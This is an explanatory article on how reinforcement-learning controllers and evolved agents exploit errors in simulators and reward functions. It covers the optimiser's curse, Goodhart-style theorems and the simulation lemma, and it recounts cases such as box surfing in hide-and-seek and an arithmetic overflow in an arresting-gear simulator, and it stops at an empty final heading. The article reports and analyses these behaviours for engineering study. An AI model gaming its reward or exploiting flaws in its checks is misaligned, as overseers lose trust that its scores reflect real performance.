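# Simulator exploitation by reinforcement learning controllers of physical systems

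## What is a simulator-trained controller, and when has it exploited its simulator?

A computer can learn to control a physical system by practising on a simulation of it. Simulator exploitation is a failure in which the practice score rises partly because of errors in the simulation. On the real system, that part of the gain disappears, or the controller performs worse than it did with less practice. Engineers have encountered or guarded against this problem in walking robots, fusion experiments, chip design and quantum devices.

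A controller reads measurements from a system and sends back commands, often many times a second. Engineers can write one by hand from equations. Reinforcement learning produces one by trial and error. A program tries out behaviour, receives a number called the *reward* that rates each step, and shifts towards behaviour that earned higher rewards. The *state* is the condition of the system at one moment, and the *action* is the command sent in response. For the four-legged robot ANYmal D, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) lists a state of 45 numbers (the body's speed and rotation, the direction of gravity, and the angle, speed and torque of 12 joints) and an action of 12 joint commands, sent 50 times a second. The *policy* is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that maps measurements to actions. Once it runs the real machine, it is the controller. An *episode*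 is one attempt, from a starting position to a time limit or a failure such as a fall.

An action can pay off long after the robot takes it, so training maximises a sum of rewards called the return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) found γ = 0.97 helpful for simple walking and chose 0.99 for copying long human movements. A reward counts about half as much as an immediate one when it is 23 steps ahead at γ = 0.97, or 69 steps ahead at 0.99. The *value* of a policy is its average return over many episodes. That average depends on what supplies the next state after each action, which in most training is a program.

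### From simulator to hardware

Early in training nearly every attempt fails, and failures on hardware are expensive. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues write in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that generating the necessary data on a physical robot is prohibitively expensive. Collecting data is even harder in fusion, because each run of a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in magnetic fields, lasts only seconds. For *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) used roughly 18,000 past experiments at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, with about four seconds of data from each, or about 20 hours in total.

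An untrained policy's failures can also break the machine. A tall, narrow plasma that drifts up or down out of control can put severe electromagnetic loads on the vessel around it. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports disruptions in 38% of a recent series of 251 discharges on that machine, which is in China, and attributes 77% of those disruptions to vertical drift.

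Simulation is also fast. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes how current simulators run thousands of robots at once on a graphics card. These simulators can run faster than real time.

Seo and colleagues' work on humanoid robots illustrates the full process, from reward design to real robots. They used fewer than ten reward terms, which favour matching a commanded speed and turning rate and staying up, and penalise jerky commands, crossed feet and a tilted torso. Episodes last at most 20 seconds and end early if anything except a foot touches the ground. Thousands of simulated robots train in parallel while the program varies their mass, friction and delays and shoves them at intervals. This domain randomisation is meant to keep the policy from depending on any one setting. The policy can walk after 15 minutes of training on one graphics card. The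 team then loaded trained policies onto two real robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1.

Engineers call it *zero-shot transfer* when a policy runs on hardware with no further training. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) did this in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, with a policy that drove all 19 control coils of a Swiss tokamak. A first attempt at transfer often disappoints and reveals something missing from the simulator, so engineers correct the simulator and train again. Within each round, though, training uses only the simulated score, so it cannot detect errors in that score.

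### A test for exploitation

No simulator is perfect, so a policy almost always performs somewhat differently on hardware than in simulation. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the difference between the simulated and real worlds from the difference in a given policy's performance in each. As a measure of a policy, the *sim-to-real gap* is the difference in performance, whatever its cause, so one cannot tell from the gap alone whether the policy exploited its simulator.

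A policy exploits a simulator error only if the error raises its training score. Researchers can look for exploitation by comparing the training score with a *reference evaluation*, a measurement closer to the truth, such as a trial on hardware, a run in a better simulator, or, for a chip, the full design process. If further training keeps raising the training score while the reference evaluation stalls or falls, the extra score is probably coming from the simulator's errors. The word "exploitation" doesn't imply intent, because training reinforces whatever behavior scores well, including behavior that does so because of an error.

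*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal version. Write S(π) for the value of a policy π in the simulator and T(π) for its true value. Simulator and reality are exploitable, for a given task and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies A and B such that

S(B) > S(A) but T(A) > T(B).

A simulator is exploitable if it ranks some policy B above a policy A that performs better in reality. If A was saved early in training and B later, this is the falling case of the test. A stall is weaker because the real gain is absent, not reversed. The definition requires only that such a pair exists, so a simulator can be exploitable even if no training run has exploited it. Showing that a simulator is exploitable therefore takes different evidence from showing that a training run exploited it.

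Comparing a policy's performance in a learned model and in the true environment has revealed exploitation in some studies but not in others. Some settings tried in *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) produced pendulum-balancing policies that earned high reward in a learned model and close to none in the true environment. In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Janner and colleagues ran a hopping robot's policy in both their learned model and the environment it imitated, and the returns agreed closely. They concluded that a policy may not exploit its model at all if each simulated run is short enough.

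The test can mislead because hardware trials are few and noisy, and a reference evaluation on a flat floor won't show real progress on rough ground. The evidence for exploitation is much stronger when someone fixes the simulator error responsible and the disagreement shrinks. Kadian and colleagues did this in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019). Their simulated robots slid along walls after a collision, and policies used the sliding as a shortcut, but the real robot had to stop when it hit an obstacle. After the researchers turned sliding off, simulated scores predicted real ones better.

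An invented example shows how exploitation differs from two similar cases. Suppose a company wants a robot to carry parcels and rewards it for forward speed. The robot's foot slips when its horizontal push exceeds a certain fraction of the load on it. That fraction is 0.5 on the real floor, but someone has entered 1.0 in the simulator, so the simulated foot grips too well.

At first the robot learns a normal gait that seldom pushes harder than 0.4. Occasionally a step goes above 0.5, and the real foot slides a little. The result is an ordinary sim-to-real gap, in which the real robot is slower than the simulated one, but gaits that work better in simulation also work better on the real robot.

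With more training, the robot learns to lean far forward and drive off its toes with a push of 0.8. The policy has exploited its simulator, because this gait is the fastest yet in simulation but makes the robot fall on the real floor.

Suppose the company then corrects the friction and every other error in the simulator. Training now produces a bounding gait that is very fast but throws the parcels off. Because the simulator is accurate, the real robot bounds just as fast as it did in simulation. The problem is that the reward left out the parcels. The policy has met the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend, which is called *specification gaming* or reward hacking.

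| Invented case | Simulated speed, earlier → later | Real speed, earlier → later |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gap | 0.8 → 1.0 m/s | 0.7 → 0.9 m/s |
| Simulator exploitation | 1.0 → 1.5 m/s | 0.9 → 0.2 m/s, with falls |
| Specification gaming, perfect simulator | 1.0 → 1.5 m/s | 1.0 → 1.5 m/s, parcels lost |

The number of delivered parcels would drop in both simulator exploitation and specification gaming, so it could not distinguish them. Comparing the controller's score in simulation with the same score measured on the real robot does. The two scores differ under exploitation but agree under specification gaming, where the score itself is at fault.

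Real cases don't always divide neatly into flawed rewards and flawed environments. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) sort 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour partly by this distinction, but acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy because reward and environment together define the task. In practice, they classify a case by whether the fix belongs in the reward or the environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the categories also overlap mathematically, proving that any instance of exploitation can be rewritten as an instance of reward hacking by choosing a suitable second reward, though the reverse does not always hold.

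The vocabulary is also unsettled, although the worry is old. Muratore and colleagues trace it to Brooks, who in 1992 warned of robot programs fitted to effects that occur only in simulation. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber gave an early and clear explanation of how a policy can do well in a simulator learned from data and fail in the actual environment, usually because it visits states unlike those in the simulator's training data. Other papers call this "model exploitation" or "model bias". *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) uses "simulator exploitation" and "reality gap" for the same phenomenon. That usage is convenient in theory, but it would count the robot with the slightly slippery foot as exploitation.

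### Four grades of evidence

Because authors use the words so loosely, it helps to grade each reported case by what its evidence can support.

In *documented exploitation*, a reference evaluation outside the training simulator found the policy's gain absent or reversed. The sliding robots are an example, with hardware as the reference and a known mechanism. The pendulum is another, but the evidence is weaker because its "true environment" was a standard simulated task.

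In *simulator-only exploitation*, the policy clearly uses a fault in the simulated physics but has not been tested outside the simulator. Dharna and colleagues retell the story of agents trained to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The seekers learned to stand on a box and surf it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let them move themselves whether or not they touched the ground. This is recognizable as a bug without a hardware test, but such a case cannot show how much worse the policy would perform on a real machine.

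*Anticipated exploitation* is exploitation that designers guard against, whether or not it has occurred. Degrave and colleagues knew that their plasma simulator represented the physics poorly in some regions, so they added penalties and stopping rules that kept the policy out of them. They called this "learned-region avoidance". It is good evidence that experts thought the risk worth guarding against, but no evidence that a policy had ever entered those regions for the reward.

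The last case is *plain mismatch*, where the simulator and the machine differ but nothing suggests that the policy gained from the difference. Sonker and colleagues trained their controller on smooth plasma profiles reconstructed after each experiment, but during a live run it had to work from a rougher real-time estimate. They report that this caused a noticeable sim-to-real gap, which any policy trained on those data would have faced.

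A case can move up this list once someone runs the missing comparison. Until then, people can easily describe a mismatch as exploitation, especially when that makes a better story.

### What stands in for reality

What a policy could exploit depends on what the simulator leaves out, and that varies a good deal between fields.

Robot simulators model contact between rigid bodies. Real materials deform and their friction changes with speed, but most simulators save computing time by reducing each contact to a few points with a simplified friction law. Aljalbout and colleagues list false internal forces and unrealistic motion among the results. Robots act on objects through contact, so their tasks depend on the least reliable part of the simulation.

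Plasma simulators start from better-understood equations. The one Degrave and colleagues used balances the magnetic force on the plasma against the pressure inside it, and tracks the currents in the coils and the vessel wall. Physicists often know in advance where such a simulator fails, so Degrave and colleagues could keep the controller out of those regions.

A learned simulator is a model fitted to recorded data. Each of its predictions becomes the input to the next, so small errors can grow, and it has no equations to rely on where the data is sparse. The published training method that Singh audited runs its model 100 steps ahead, or two seconds of walking, for every policy update.

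Chip placement, the task of arranging the blocks of a circuit on a surface, usually involves no simulated physics during training. The training score is a *proxy reward*, a quantity that is quick to compute and stands in for the one designers care about. It typically includes an estimate of total wire length and a penalty for crowding, as *PPAPlace* (2026) describes. The finished design's power use, speed and area are known only after many further steps, including routing every wire. *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025) warns that the proxy measures may not reflect those results accurately. By the standard applied to the parcel robot, this is a fault in the score. But engineers can compute what the proxy approximates, given enough time, so they can compare it with a reference evaluation just as they would for a robot.

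Researchers mostly train controllers for quantum devices on a mathematical model of the device, and *Quantum control of solid state qubits via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the resulting dependence of the solution on that model "model bias". In many of these studies, the policy also reads the complete quantum state at every step. This is possible in a simulator but not on a real device, because measuring the state disturbs the evolution that the policy is meant to control.

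## Why does optimisation seek out a simulator's errors?

An error in a simulator can lower a policy's score as easily as raise it. These errors don't cancel out, because training keeps the policies with the highest scores, and a very high score is probably due in part to errors that raised it.

### The best score is usually too high

A policy has a true value J(θ), where θ stands for the parameters of its neural network, and a score Ĵ(θ) in the simulator. We assume that the simulator is imperfect but its scores are unbiased. This means that for any policy picked in advance, Ĵ(θ) is too high in some versions of the simulator and too low in others, but equals J(θ) on average.

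Now pick the policy with the highest score instead. Let θ* be the policy that is truly best. It is one of the candidates, so the highest score can't be lower than its score:

max Ĵ(θ) ≥ Ĵ(θ*)

This holds however the errors happen to fall, so it also holds on average. The average of the right-hand side is J(θ*), the best true value available. Writing E for the average,

E[max Ĵ(θ)] ≥ max J(θ).

*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) calls the difference between the two sides the *simulation optimisation bias*. The bias is zero only if the truly best policy scores highest whatever the errors are.

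The bias can be large. Suppose every policy is truly worth 0 and each score carries an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score then averages about 1.54 among 10 policies, 2.51 among 100, 3.24 among 1,000 and 4.9 among a million, even though no policy is better than any other.

Decision analysts know a closely related effect, which arises when people choose the option with the highest estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006) named it in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The curse is the amount by which the chosen option's estimated value exceeds its true value. It averages 0.85 for three equally good options whose estimates have errors of standard deviation 1. It shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the choice then depends more on those values and less on the errors. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to that paper, put the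 average at 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart. The original paper gave 0.22 for the first case because of an error in its simulation model.

Now suppose the policies' true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, and the best of 1,000 scores is about 4.58. True value and error contribute equally to this spread, so a policy's true value is on average half its score, and the winner's is about 2.29. Searching more policies still helps, since a policy picked at random is worth 0 on average and the best-scoring of 100 is worth about 1.77. But the policy with the highest true value among the 1,000 is worth about 3.24, and choosing by score usually misses it.

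In this example, half of every gain in simulation comes from the simulator's errors. Real performance also rises, so anyone comparing early and late policies on hardware would see what looks like an ordinary sim-to-real gap.

The example makes simulators look better than they are in one respect, because it gives each policy a separate error. If someone has entered the wrong friction, it is wrong for every policy in every run, and running more episodes won't average the error away. Muratore, Gienger and Peters therefore train on several simulators whose parameters they draw at random. They illustrate the remaining problem with a person in a catapult, on either Mars or Venus, who must set the spring to fly as low as possible without knowing which planet it is. Suppose the two planets are equally likely and the person prepares with three random draws. One time in eight, all three draws are Mars.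 The best setting for those draws exactly cancels the pre-extension of the Martian spring, so the predicted height is zero. The pre-extension is different on Venus, so the same setting would launch the person into the air there.

The bias shrinks as the number of sampled simulators grows, and the training algorithm, SPOTA, uses a related estimate to decide when to stop. However, the "true" value in the proof is the average over all the simulators that could have been sampled, so the proof doesn't cover a real robot that is unlike any of them.

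### When a rare bug wins

Optimisation does less harm when a simulator's errors are normally distributed, because large errors are so rare. An error of more than five standard deviations in a policy's favour occurs about once in 3.5 million tries. Errors caused by bugs in a physics program don't follow this distribution. If a simulated foot catches in the floor and flings the robot forward, the policy could receive more reward than it would from any gait that doesn't exploit the bug.

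Suppose everything else stays the same, but one policy in 1,000 triggers a bug worth 100 points, and good and bad policies are equally likely to trigger it. The average true value of the winner changes as follows.

| Policies tried | Winner's true value, normal errors only | Winner's true value, with the rare bug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.06 |

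Among 1,000 policies there is a 63% chance that at least one triggers the bug. If exactly one does, it wins by a wide margin in simulation, but its real performance is on average no better than that of a policy picked at random. Trying 1,000 policies therefore gives a worse result than trying 10. Among 10,000 policies about ten have the bug, and the search can pick the better performers among them, so the last figure recovers slightly.

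That recovery depends on the bug having one fixed payoff. If there is always a rarer bug with a bigger payoff, the highest scores go to whichever policy found the most rewarding bug. The error is then *heavy-tailed*, meaning the chance of an error larger than x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, whereas normally distributed errors are *light-tailed*.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved how much this matters. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They were mainly interested in language models, but two of their theorems apply to any score U = V + X, where V is the true value and X an independent error. The theorems describe the average of V among candidates that score above a threshold, as the threshold rises without limit:

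- If X is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense than the one above) and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the average of V falls back to its average over all candidates. Extreme selection achieves nothing.
- If the tail of X shrinks faster than any exponential, and V has a finite average but no upper limit, the average of V grows without limit.

A controller's score in simulation can be treated as the sum of its true performance and the simulator's error. The score can be extreme because both are large or because one is enormous. When the errors are heavy-tailed, an enormous error is by far the more likely explanation.

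On the way to that limit, stricter selection can raise the average true value before lowering it. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) took true values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and added errors that follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. As they selected more strictly, the average true value rose, then dropped sharply, and ended where it would have been with no selection. They conclude, as a rough rule, that keeping fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive even if score and true value have a correlation of 0.99.

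It is less clear how far the theorems apply to robots. A simulated score usually has a ceiling, since rewards are limited and episodes end, and a quantity with a ceiling can't strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it gets large enough and follows a heavy-tailed distribution over the range it covers. Training also repeatedly alters one policy towards higher scores instead of drawing policies from a fixed pool, so it may reach a bug that blind sampling would almost never find.

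The assumption that errors are independent of true value is a bigger worry. It fails for the invented parcel robot, whose leaning gait relies on the simulated floor gripping too firmly, so the robot scores well in simulation but falls on the real floor. Without independence, even light-tailed errors can ruin the result. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of true value, but affect only policies of middling true value. The highest scores then belong almost entirely to middling policies with large positive errors.

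Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out the case where true value and error are both normal but related. Let a be the variance of the true values, b the variance of the errors and c the covariance between them, which is negative if the errors favour bad policies. Among candidates with very high scores, the average true value is the score multiplied by roughly

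(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the fraction is one half, as in the earlier example. They assume that true values vary more than errors do, which keeps the fraction positive. If errors vary more and strongly favour bad policies, it turns negative. For instance, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 it is −0.25, so policies with higher scores are worse on average.

A single wrong constant can do similar damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang wrote a toy simulation of a person using a recommendation service and set one constant to 50 instead of 5, which understated how far the recommendations would shift the person's taste. They tried 100,000 versions of the recommender. Scores under the wrong and right constants had a correlation of 0.8, but the version that scored highest under the wrong constant, with 61,099, scored only 986 under the right one. The best version under the right constant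 scored 56,539.

### How small errors add up over an episode

The examples so far attach one error to each policy's score. In a simulator, an error enters at each step where the program gets the next state wrong. A result called the *simulation lemma* gives an upper limit on how much these errors can add up to.

The lemma comes in several versions, so the conventions matter. Here rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the simulator and the real system pay the same rewards but differ in what follows each action. Each of them assigns probabilities to the possible next states. The *total variation distance* between two such sets of probabilities is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event. It is 0 if they agree completely and 1 if they have nothing in common. If this distance is at most ε for every state and action, then for every policy π

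|S(π) − T(π)| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²,

where S and T are the simulated and true values and γ is the discount, as before. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, measure ε as a sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance, so their version has an extra 2 in the denominator.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, a policy that earns the full reward of 1 at every step has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. At each step the simulator errs with a probability of at most 0.001, and an error can lose at most all the later reward, which is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99. The expected loss is therefore at most 0.099 per step. Over an endless episode, the discounted weights of the steps sum to 100, so the value can be off by up to 9.9, about a tenth of the maximum return.

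This sum counts some losses twice, since an attempt that has already lost everything cannot lose more. Lobel and Parr removed the double counting, which lowers the result from 9.9 to 9.0. The correction matters more for worse simulators. At ε = 0.02, the older formula gives 198, which is more than the entire scale, while the corrected one gives 66.

They also proved that no smaller limit is possible, using a pair of systems that reaches it exactly. The same example can describe a robot if their simulator and reality are swapped. At every step, the real robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling and being unable to get up, and the simulator leaves these falls out. The policy is worth 100 in simulation and 91 in reality. At 50 commands a second, the real robot would fall after 20 seconds on average.

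Most simulator errors do much less harm than this limit allows. For example, a robot's foot may land a millimetre from where the simulator predicted, and the next step corrects for it. An error reaches the limit only if it occurs at every step, always in the same direction, and each time loses all the reward still to come. A policy chosen without regard to the simulator would rarely come close to the limit.

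A trained policy can come much closer, because its actions determine which states it visits. Dann and colleagues point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on a single transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. They also prove that, under a smoothness condition, the largest gap for any policy is at most a constant times the best return in a different task. In that task, an agent acts in the real system and its reward at each step is the size of the simulator's error there. Finding the policy with the largest gap therefore closely resembles an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Normal training rewards a high score rather than error itself, so it steers the policy only towards errors that raise the score, and away from errors that make good behaviour look bad.

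Both kinds of error matter when engineers use a simulator to choose a policy. The simulator may overrate the policy it ranks first and underrate the one that is truly best, so the loss from choosing the wrong one can be twice the limit, or about 18 out of 100 in the example. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a version for episodes with a fixed number of steps H and no discount, where the loss is at most 2H²ε. A 20-second walk at 50 commands a second has 1,000 steps. With ε = 0.001, the formula gives a limit of 2,000, which guarantees nothing because the loss cannot exceed 1,000.

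### The policy moves to where nobody checked

The lemma requires a value of ε that holds in every state, which nobody can measure. Engineers check a simulator against recordings, usually from earlier controllers. As training changes the policy, the robot visits different states. This *policy-induced distribution shift* can make even a careful check against those recordings worthless.

Suppose a simulator is perfect except in one unusual posture, where its error is 0.5. The recordings used to test it contain that posture once in 10,000 steps, so the engineers measure an average error of 0.00005 and accept the simulator. If the posture earns a high reward in simulation, the newly trained policy may spend half its time there. The simulator's average error would then be 0.25, which is 5,000 times what the engineers measured, even though the simulator has not changed.

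Dann and colleagues measure this with κ, the largest ratio, for any policy under consideration, between how often the policy visits a state and action and how often that pair appears in the test data. In their guarantees, the gap between simulated and true value is at most a constant times κ times the average error on the data. Here κ is at least 5,000. If the recordings had missed the posture altogether, κ would be infinite and the guarantee would give no bound. According to the review by Muratore and colleagues, Koos and colleagues had already suggested in 2010 that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on phenomena that the simulation reproduces poorly.

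Running the policy on hardware exposes some of these errors. If the simulator overestimated how well the unusual posture works, the first real trial will probably reveal it, and engineers can correct the simulator. But if the simulator underestimates how well an action works, the policy avoids that action, so its recordings contain nothing that would correct the mistake. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in retail. When a shop sells out, its sales show that customers wanted everything it stocked, but not whether they would have bought more. Updating the simulator from those sales can therefore leave the shop's orders too small indefinitely. Without outside knowledge, the only remedy is to try actions that the simulator predicts will do badly, which may lose money in the meantime.

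Trying a few random actions on the real system may not be enough to improve a simulator-trained policy. Wagenmaker and colleagues constructed a case in which improving such a policy by more than a certain amount, using data collected by running it with random actions mixed in, takes a number of real episodes that grows as 2^H, where H is the number of steps in an episode. For 30 steps, that is on the order of a billion episodes.

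### From the mathematics to a particular failure

These results explain why exploitation is likely, but they can't show that it caused any given failure. The simulation lemma holds for every policy, including hand-written ones that were never optimised, so a large drop in performance on hardware is compatible with the lemma whether or not training contributed to it. The optimiser's curse can't show the cause either, since the winner in the example with 1,000 policies lost half its score in reality and was still the best choice given the scores.

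Wagenmaker and colleagues also report a real failure of this ambiguous kind. They trained a policy in simulation to push a puck with a Franka robot arm, but it failed in all six trials on the real arm. They reasonably attribute this to the mismatch between simulation and reality, but the failures don't show whether the policy relied on some quirk of the simulated puck or learned a sensible push that needed more precision than the simulator could offer. To find out, someone would have to test earlier versions of the policy on the arm, or find the faulty part of the simulator, correct it and train again.

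## What have robot controllers exploited?

Simulated robots have exploited errors in how simulators handle time, contact, friction, motors and sensor noise. Most of the well-known controllers were never run on hardware, and people often mistakenly describe faults in the reward as faults in the physics.

Many of the older cases come from *digital evolution*, in which a program scores a population of simulated creatures or controllers, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats. Like reinforcement learning, it keeps whatever scores well, so it can exploit a simulator's errors in the same way. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) selected 32 first-hand accounts of such cases from 90 submissions for *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. The paper is a "greatest hits" collection, so it shows what kinds of exploit are possible but not how common they are.

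### Time steps and free energy

The part of a simulator that computes motion is called a physics engine. It advances time in small steps, often a few thousandths of a second long. At each step it adds up the forces on every body and works out a new position and velocity. The simplest rule, Euler's method, treats velocity and acceleration as constant during a step of length h:

new position = position + h × velocity

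new velocity = velocity + h × acceleration

In reality the acceleration changes during the step, and ignoring this can add energy. If a body part swings back and forth f times a second, like a weight on a spring, each step multiplies its energy by

1 + (2πfh)².

With time steps of a thousandth of a second, a part that swings once a second gains about 4% in energy over that second. A part that swings ten times a second ends the second with 51 times its starting energy. Slow movements therefore look realistic, while rapid twitching creates energy from nothing.

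Karl Sims, known for his 1994 study of evolved virtual creatures, was trying to evolve swimmers made of connected blocks. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator used a simple Euler method that worked well for typical motion, but some creatures swam at unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. Sims fixed the fault, and the creatures then evolved other ways of moving. This is simulator-only exploitation, since nobody built the creatures. Many engines now compute the new velocity first and use it to update the position, which prevents the steady growth in energy that the simple Euler method can cause.

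Time steps also cause errors when bodies collide. An engine that checks for contact once per step can miss the moment a foot reaches the floor. At 2 metres per second, a foot can sink a centimetre into the floor during a 5-millisecond step. Many engines then push the two bodies apart as a compressed spring would. A real spring stores only the energy that the foot loses in compressing it, but the simulated spring is already compressed when it first appears, so it can give the foot extra energy.

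Suppose the foot weighs half a kilogram and the spring has a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre. The foot arrives with 1 joule of energy, and the one-centimetre overlap adds another 2.5 joules. A real floor could return at most 1 joule, but the simulated floor could return 3.5. Halving the time step would halve the overlap and cut the extra energy to about 0.6 joules. Engineers can also add damping, which absorbs energy during contact.

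Nick Cheney and colleagues found a similar exploit when they evolved the bodies of soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots made of fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. Their bottom cells sank into the ground between steps, the simulator pushed them out, and the resulting vibration moved the robots quickly across the floor. Because the time step depended on the robot's body, the search could make the physics less accurate by changing the body. The team increased the damping, raised the minimum size and changed how the simulator chose its time step. These robots also existed only in simulation.

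### Impossible grip and unreal force

Friction limits how hard a foot can push sideways without slipping. In the usual model, the limit is the load on the foot multiplied by a friction coefficient, and it is the same in every horizontal direction. The allowed pushes, drawn as arrows from a single point, therefore fill a circle. Circles are awkward to compute with, so some engines use a polygon instead, which is one of the simplifications that Aljalbout and colleagues list.

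The crudest version limits the forward and sideways pushes separately, which turns the circle into a square. The square's corners are 41% further from the centre than its sides, so a simulated foot that pushes diagonally can grip 41% harder than friction allows. A policy could therefore gain grip by turning the robot's body relative to the simulator's axes.

In *NERO*, a video game in which players train robot soldiers, players were meant to place walls so that the robots would learn to walk around them. During the game's development, the robots instead evolved a wiggle that let them climb straight up the walls. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in the game's engine, which the developers had to work around.

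Controllers can also exploit simplified motor models. In the simplest simulations, a joint delivers whatever torque, or turning force, the policy commands. Jiang and Tan (2021) point out in *Learning an Accurate Physics Simulator via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that real motors weaken at higher speeds. They name unmodelled details of motors and contact as major causes of the sim-to-real gap, although they tested their remedy only by moving policies between two simulators. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that a sudden demand for power also reduces the available torque by lowering the battery's voltage, an effect that simulators rarely include. A gait that relies on large bursts of torque can therefore score well in simulation but be impossible for the real robot.

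The agents that learned to play hide-and-seek had an even less realistic source of force. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams in the MuJoCo physics engine. After a preparation phase, the seekers gained 1 point at each step if they could see any hider and lost 1 otherwise. The hiders received the opposite. Neither team earned points for touching the boxes and ramps in the environment.

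After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. The seekers later learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps in place at the edge of the play area. After 380 million games, the seekers began the box surfing described earlier, using a locked ramp to climb onto the box. The researchers had thought the ramp locking would be the last stage.

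A person standing on a box can't move it by pulling on it, because each pull exerts an equal and opposite force on the person. But the game's movement command pushed the agent without any such opposing force, so an agent holding the box beneath it carried the box along. MuJoCo computed the motion correctly from the forces it received, so the fault was in how the designers turned commands into forces.

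The hiders eventually countered by locking every box before the seekers could use it. Competition produced this defence without making the physics any more realistic. The surfing was not obvious from the usual measurements because it raised the average movement of boxes only slightly.

OpenAI, the company behind the work, wrote that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine. Packt Hub, a technology site, described two more examples from the project. Hiders exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves upwards by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle. All of this is simulator-only exploitation, because the agents were simulated spheres with no real robot to compare them with.

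Controllers can even exploit the way a computer stores numbers. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. Each aircraft hooks a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Solutions scored higher when they put less stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a slow search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

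Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary program, so he suspected the physics simulator. The solutions created a force too large for the computer to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero, like a car's odometer passing its highest number. The simulator therefore recorded no stress, although a real aircraft would have experienced the enormous force. This exploit, too, works only in the simulator. Feldt caught it because the score was too good for such a hard problem.

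### When the reward is at fault

Sims's creatures also found tricks that involved no error in the physics. When he rewarded them for their average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds, they evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over. Some somersaulted to travel further. A real tower also moves quickly as it falls, so a better physics engine would not have prevented this. Sims instead gave each creature time to fall before he began to measure its speed.

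A later project by Peter Krcah shows how hard it can be to fix a reward. Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, and first rewarded the greatest height reached by the centre of gravity. Some creatures became tall towers that scored well without moving. He then rewarded the height reached by the block that had started lowest. This time, some creatures became long poles with a heavy head. They toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, scoring nearly ten times better than before.

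People often cite a brick-flipping robot arm as a simulator exploit. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained this simulated arm, which had a three-fingered hand, to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for a finished stack, because random movements almost never produced one. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for partial progress. In the published version, the arm received 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it. A brick counted as grasped once it was at least 3 centimetres above the table.

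While designing these rewards, the team found that the arm sometimes flipped the brick over. They had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. A point near the bottom rises when the brick turns over, so the arm could collect the reward without picking the brick up. In another failure, the arm held the brick but did not stack it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

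Both are examples of specification gaming. Popov and colleagues ran the study in simulation, though they say that initial trials on a real arm generally agreed with the simulator. If they had used the faulty reward on the real arm, flipping the brick would have earned reward there too. With a corrected reward and training that sometimes began partway through the task, their final policy stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 simulated attempts.

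### Controllers that reached a real robot

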